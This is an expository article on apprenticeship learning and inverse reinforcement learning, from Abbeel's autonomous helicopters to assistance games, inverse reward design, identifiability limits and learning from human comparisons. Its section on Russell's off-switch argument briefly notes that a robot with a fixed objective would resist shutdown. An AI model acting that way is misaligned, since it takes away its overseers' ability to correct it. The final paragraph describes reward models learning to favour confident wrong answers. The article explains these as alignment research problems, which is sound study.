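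The inferred path can be better than every demonstration because the pilot's errors vary from flight to flight. The learner can therefore outperform the expert, which it couldn't do if it only matched the expert's performance. But if the pilot makes the same mistake every time, the algorithm includes it in the inferred path unless someone's advice rules it out.

### From a path to a flight

With the demonstrations aligned, the team fits a separate dynamics model for each moment of the manoeuvre. To build the model for moment t, they give data from moment t′ the weight

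W(t′) = exp(−(t − t′)²/σ²)

with σ between one and two seconds. If σ is one second, data from a second away counts for 37% and data from two seconds away for about 2%. Nobody measures the air around the rotor, but it moves in much the same way each time the helicopter reaches the same point, so knowing how far along the manoeuvre is makes up for much of what the rough model leaves out.

Abbeel and colleagues next chose a reward function that penalises departures from the inferred path. They found that a fairly wide range of choices worked, and they think this is because the helicopter could fly the inferred path almost exactly. The choice had often mattered much more with their earlier hand-written paths.

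The algorithm infers a trajectory rather than reward weights. Both Coates and colleagues and Abbeel and colleagues distinguish their method from IRL for this reason, although the 2010 account also puts trajectory inference under the heading "Learning a Reward Function from Multiple Demonstrations". That heading is defensible because a reward that penalizes leaving a path has to include the path. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control*, the article that the 2009 commentary accompanied, also lists reward parameters among the choices that demonstrations helped the team make. But a path for a loop does not show how to fly a roll, while a learned set of trade-offs could apply to both. Retracing a good path is enough for a helicopter in an empty sky, though it would not work in changing traffic.

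Before the flight, the computer worked out a controller for the whole trajectory. During the flight, it replanned 20 times a second, looking two seconds ahead from wherever the helicopter was. Simulations showed that looking five seconds ahead would be ideal, but the computer was too slow for that. In two seconds, the helicopter could usually get about 80% of the way back to its path. On a calm day, it could complete an airshow without replanning, though less accurately. In a wind of about 20 miles per hour, some manoeuvres were possible only with replanning. During one tic-toc, the wind pushed the helicopter so far off its path that it had to turn 90 degrees to get back.

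The last step is to learn from the helicopter's own flights. The computer flies the path much more consistently than a person, so each flight adds data from the region where the model must be accurate. Updating the model and the controller took seconds, so the team could run several tests on one eight-minute tank of fuel. The root-mean-square position error fell from 3.29 metres in the first autonomous airshow to 1.75 metres after relearning.

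### How well the helicopters flew

The helicopter completed the tic-toc on its first attempt with an inferred path. In continuous rolls, where the helicopter should stay in place, its position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres for the 2006 controller, and it used less thrust. The new controller had both a better path and better dynamics models, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

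The airshow errors measure the helicopter's distance from the inferred path, so they are evidence that the controller follows the path, but not that the path is good. The main evidence that the path is good is the opinion of the pilot, Garett Oku, who agreed that the computer flew better than he had in the demonstrations. Oku built the helicopters and worked with the team, so he was not an independent judge. Eric Feron of Georgia Tech, who had worked on autonomous helicopters at MIT, said in the Stanford news release that the range of manoeuvres was by far the largest in the field.

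The team used demonstrations differently for autorotation, the emergency procedure for landing without engine power. The helicopter first glides down while the air keeps its rotor turning. At 9 metres it pitches back to slow down, and from half a metre it settles on to the ground using the rotor's remaining speed. For the glide, the team set target speeds typical of the pilot's glides. For the slowing-down phase, they took his best demonstration and slowed it further, so that it ended with no forward speed.

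The engineers changed the demonstration because the pilot and the computer are good at different things. The pilot judges height more accurately, so he prefers to come in fast and convert speed into rotor rotation at the right moment. The computer measures the rotor's speed more accurately and does not need such a large reserve. The safest landing is therefore different for each, which engineers had to recognize. The helicopter landed this way 25 times without damage.

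Chaos is often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre. The helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning rapidly around its own vertical axis. The spin made the motion too irregular for the existing method, so the team redesigned the controller to steer only the disc that the rotor sweeps out and ignore which way the nose points. The controller could then follow a path learned from demonstrations of ordinary flips while the helicopter spun at a target rate of 320 degrees a second. At that rate the body turns 16 degrees between commands, so the controller rotates each command by half that angle to compensate.

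Abbeel and colleagues do not formally guarantee that the controllers are robust to changes in the helicopter's mass, its engine or the density of the air. Based on many successful flights and simulations, they judge the system nearly as reliable as a human pilot for most manoeuvres, and they point out that human pilots offer no better guarantee. The helicopter also depended on ground equipment. A desktop workstation did the calculations, and two or more cameras tracked the helicopter's position, because a satellite receiver loses its signal when the helicopter turns over.

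Each new manoeuvre usually needs its own demonstrations, although the team could teach one in less than an hour. For longer missions, Abbeel and colleagues propose learning a library of short manoeuvres and using a planner to sequence them. A demonstration can sometimes be used to teach a different manoeuvre, as with the chaos manoeuvre, but only after people have worked out how the two are related.

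### Robots that did learn reward weights

The same research group did learn reward weights from demonstrations for other robots, where following a fixed path would have been useless. In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) used a few demonstrations to infer how a robotic car should trade off several costs. These covered the route's curvature and smoothness, the distance to obstacles and how well the car kept to the main directions of the car park. A driver demonstrated a style in one car park, and the car then used the learned weights to plan its own route through another. The styles included careful driving, sloppy driving and driving that freely used reverse.

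Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007), in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, taught a four-legged robot to cross extreme terrain. Even an expert has trouble demonstrating a full crossing, because it requires choosing the best position for every foot over the whole terrain. The teacher instead marked a good route for the body across a fairly simple practice board, and about 20 footholds, each the best within a small area around a step. From these labels, the algorithm learned weights for 25 features, which the robot used to plan its way across boards not used in training. Kolter and colleagues reported better results on extreme terrain than any published work they knew of.

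## What proposals for learning human values took from the method

The idea of inferring a reward from behaviour came out of research on insects. In 1997 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was discussing with colleagues how to train a simulated insect to move like a real one, and nobody knew what reward to give it. As Russell recounts in *Human Compatible* (2019), he noticed on a walk to the supermarket that the slope and the uneven paving changed his gait, and realised that the group had the problem backwards. They already had the behaviour and needed the reward that would explain it. (Economists had worked on a similar problem since the late 1970s, under another name.)

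In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) give two uses for solving the inverse reinforcement learning problem, which are acquiring a skill and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is meant for acquiring skills, but value learning, in which an AI system learns what people want instead of being given a fixed objective, depends on the second use. Skalse and Abate (2022) make the same distinction in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write that for imitation it is not fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps the learner imitate.

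The difference between matching a driver and knowing the driver's reward matters when circumstances change. Suppose a learner has matched the driver on a three-lane road, and roadworks then close the right lane. The learner's final weights are not a reliable guide to driving in the remaining two lanes. A learner that knew the driver's reward could work out what to do. Matching also limits the learner to roughly the driver's standard, while much of the promise of AI is in doing some things better than people can.

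### Assistance games

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell find two faults in the obvious plan for value learning, which is to have a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. First, a robot that infers that someone wants coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if the robot were not there, teaches it badly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The paper cites Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm several times.

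They propose a game between a person and a robot, which Russell later called an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the robot;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and some parameters θ that describe what the person wants;
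- starting probabilities for the state and for θ;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a value of θ, which determines the person's reward. Only the person sees θ, but the robot knows the probabilities used in the draw. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the person's reward, so the robot gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it to the robot, although the game has no rules about teaching or learning.

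Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. This one is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that one can treat the two players as a single planner who cannot see θ, and that the best robot policy depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. But at each step the planner must still decide what the person would do under every possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, that makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible instructions for the person alone. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information about the game. Their method also doesn't require the person to be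 perfectly rational.

### Why a teacher should not act like an expert

Apprenticeship learning is a two-phase special case of the game. The person and the robot take turns acting in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. If the person ignores the robot and collects as much reward as possible during the learning phase, the robot's best response is to run IRL on what it sees and then maximise the average reward function, weighted by its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to matching the person's feature counts, and they cite Abbeel and Ng for the underlying result.

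A person showing a robot what she values can usually do better than to act as an expert would. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot, which starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If θ = 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, a loss of 0.02. But the robot then concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

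Making one of each is better than making two staples when 1 + 50 is more than 92(1 − θ), the value of 92 staples, that is, when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these limits she makes one of each, and outside them she makes two of whichever she prefers. The robot's best replies to this new rule are the ones it was already giving, so neither player can gain by changing. The robot never learns θ exactly, but it almost always makes what it would have made if it had known θ.

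Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where the reward depends on how close the robot is to certain points. For the first half of the time, a simulated person steers the robot. The robot then starts again from a random square and acts alone, using maximum entropy IRL to estimate the reward. One kind of simulated person steers as an expert. The other picks the path τ that maximises

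φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) is the path's feature counts, φ_θ the counts that the robot would expect from someone with reward θ, and η the importance of teaching relative to collecting reward. In the example they show, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. The teacher visits both good areas.

The comparison used 3 features and then 10, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions each time. Teaching did significantly better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, the error in its reward function, and the error in the behaviour it predicted. On the last two, the advantage was larger with 3 features. In a further test, the robot learned best when it expected the person to be fairly good but not perfect. A demonstration carries no information if the robot expects random behaviour, and too many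 reward functions lead to the same path if it expects perfection.

The experiment used a simulated teacher instead of people, and the teacher was programmed with how the robot would interpret every move. Real users don't have this information. Still, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the learner, which would violate the assumption of expert behaviour in most IRL methods, including the 2004 algorithm.

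### A written reward as evidence

A demonstration is not the only thing from which a machine can infer what someone wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same reasoning to a reward function that an engineer has written down. The engineer had particular situations in mind, and the written reward is evidence only about what she wants in those. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that she really values in the training environment:

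P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature counts of a robot that follows the written weights in the training environment, and β is how good the engineer is at choosing those weights. Bayes' rule inverts this to give the probability of each w. The exact calculation is intractable, so one of the paper's approximations treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃ and runs maximum entropy IRL on them. *Inverse Reward Design* draws on IRL in general. It cites Ng and Russell, Ziebart and colleagues, and Syed and Schapire, but not Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper.

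In a test of inverse reward design, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, and forgets that there might be lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map is lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it cannot tell how bad lava is. It then plans for the worst reward function it considers plausible and goes around the lava. This worked even when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. It worked less well when the engineer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

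Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot cautious enough to avoid everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They think asking the engineer would be better than always assuming the worst.

### Russell's case for uncertain machines

*Human Compatible* turns these ideas into a general proposal for building AI. Russell wants machines to have the sole objective of satisfying human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to learn about them from human behaviour. He cites the 2004 paper for the guarantee that IRL algorithms can learn enough about someone's preferences to do as well as that person. This slightly overstates the result, since the algorithm can match the expert without learning those preferences. He also calls Abbeel's helicopters the most striking example of IRL in practice, although Abbeel's team inferred a path and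 chose the reward weights themselves.

His main argument for uncertainty concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is u, which the robot doesn't know. It can act at once, or it can wait and let her switch it off if she objects. If P(u) is the probability that the robot gives to each value, then

value of acting = ∫ u P(u) du, over all u

value of waiting = ∫ u P(u) du, over positive u only

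because she stops the action whenever u is negative. The value of waiting is never lower, and the two are equal only if the robot is certain that she will not object. If u is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5. A robot with a fixed objective has no such reason to leave its off switch alone.

The proof assumes that the person knows what she wants and acts on it. Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, though the assumption that people are rational is probably less accurate. He reports that the results still hold when human behaviour is somewhat random, but he does not yet report what happens with the complexities of real people.

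### One behaviour, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), which cites both the 2000 and the 2004 papers, argues that observation can never establish what an imperfect person wants. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

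Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea every morning. The observer has at least three explanations:

1. She is rational and wants coffee. Her reward is 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
2. She is perfectly anti-rational and wants tea. Both the reward and the planner are reversed, so she picks what she likes least.
3. She is indifferent to rewards. Her planner picks coffee whatever the reward function, so she could want anything at all.

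One can construct all three for any policy, however complicated, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. All three fit the person's behavior perfectly and make the same predictions, so no further observation can distinguish them. This is worse than the usual ambiguity of IRL, which an observer can largely resolve by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

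When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three explanations above add little more than a few short instructions to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. For any sensible pair (p, R), the reversed pair (−p, −R) adds only two minus signs to the program.

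The pair we would call correct is probably more complicated than these. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for goods, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone does not supply this information. A preference for simple explanations would therefore favour the absurd pairs.

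This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But the reversal (−p, −R) does not depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to leave an observer unsure whether to help or to do the opposite.

The objection does not undermine Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which holds for both the reward weights w and their negation, −w. A learner that matches an anti-rational expert therefore scores about as badly as the expert. The objection matters when a machine is meant to improve on the person, because it then has to identify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes.

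Christiano made a related point in 2015 about IRL in general. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open. He argued that more accurate predictions don't help, because a perfect model of a person's behaviour only lets a machine imitate the person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of human error, and this "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." He thought simple error models may be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

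### When the model of the person is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a simple model of the person and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate worked out how far a person may depart from such a model before IRL learns the wrong reward. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. Under a stricter test, the learned reward must also rank all other policies in the same order.

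| Model of the person | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a best action | Survives no error in the model | Fails even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann: better actions are exponentially more likely | Survives if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Survives only a wrong guess at how random the person is |
| Maximum causal entropy: trades reward against randomness | No simple condition | Survives only a wrong guess at the weight on randomness |

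The Boltzmann model does fairly well on the first test. It can handle many kinds of human mistakes, as long as the best action remains the most common one. But it fails when a systematic bias leads a person to choose the wrong action most of the time.

None of the three models is safe if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong dynamics model. Suppose someone takes 10 points now over a prize she values at 12 but would receive ten steps later. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, that is sensible, because the later prize is worth only about 4.2 to her now. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that she values the prize at no more than about 11. If it later has to choose between that prize and another worth 11.5, available at the same time, it wrongly picks the second. Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because IRL researchers usually pick γ somewhat arbitrarily.

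They also show that none of these models can guarantee a reward that leads to the right policies under any new dynamics, even if the model of the person is perfect. This matters for value learning, where the learned reward is meant to be used in new situations. However, the results are about whether exact agreement can be guaranteed in the worst case, and they do not measure how much harm a small error would do. Giving the learner advance information that only certain kinds of reward are possible can sometimes avoid the problem.

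### Assumptions, doubt and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless, because people infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A machine could start from some of these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because observation alone cannot establish them. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, but it is too crude. A machine using it will infer that a commuter who takes the same wrong turn every day likes the longer route.

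*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes more specifically that people plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. A person can then want something and still take steps that fail to achieve it, and the machine can recognise the goal from the failed attempt. This handles mistakes that come from limited planning, but other mistakes require further assumptions.

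Another reply is to keep the machine uncertain, so that it asks or waits where it might be wrong. This only helps if the machine hasn't already ruled out the truth. In Russell's example, a robot is sure that a paperclip is worth at least 25 cents to someone and that a paperclip and a staple together are worth a dollar. It offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. The robot believes she has turned down at least a dollar for something worth at most 75 cents, so it treats her refusal as a mistake. The mistake is smallest if a paperclip is worth exactly 25 cents, so each further refusal makes the robot more certain of that value, although her real value must be lower. Russell's remedy is to start by giving every possible value some probability. That is easy for the price of a paperclip, but for human values in general it requires a list of everything people might care about.

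Researchers have also looked for evidence other than demonstrations, such as written rewards, answers to questions and comparisons. These can provide information about situations that no demonstration covers. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to them, because giving an answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person would give the wrong one. Christiano's table of everything a person would do includes what that person would say if asked.

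### From demonstrations to comparisons

Learning from human comparisons has had the most practical success. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body. They cite Ng and Russell's paper for IRL, but not Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, and describe their method as an instance of the assistance game in which the person can only state preferences.

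Three processes run side by side. An RL algorithm trains a policy on the current estimate of the reward. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network then adjusts the estimated reward to predict these choices, using the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance that the person prefers the better clip. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this to about 71%. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the method goes back and forth between adjusting a reward and improving a policy, but its reward does not come from the gap between the learner and an expert, so the learner can become better than any person at the task.

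The method nearly matched RL trained on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons for each. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary RL because people rewarded progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the learner never finished the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour, but the authors supplied that feedback themselves and had no true reward to measure the result against.

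The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to endless rallies.

The method was attractive partly because of its low cost. It needed human feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

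Developers of language models later adopted the same procedure. People compare two answers to a request, a network learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model using the network's scores as the reward. Developers usually start with demonstrations, training the model to imitate answers that people have written, which is behaviour cloning. Human error is again a problem when people compare answers. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the network learns to score confidence above accuracy, and the formula cannot distinguish this mistake from a preference.
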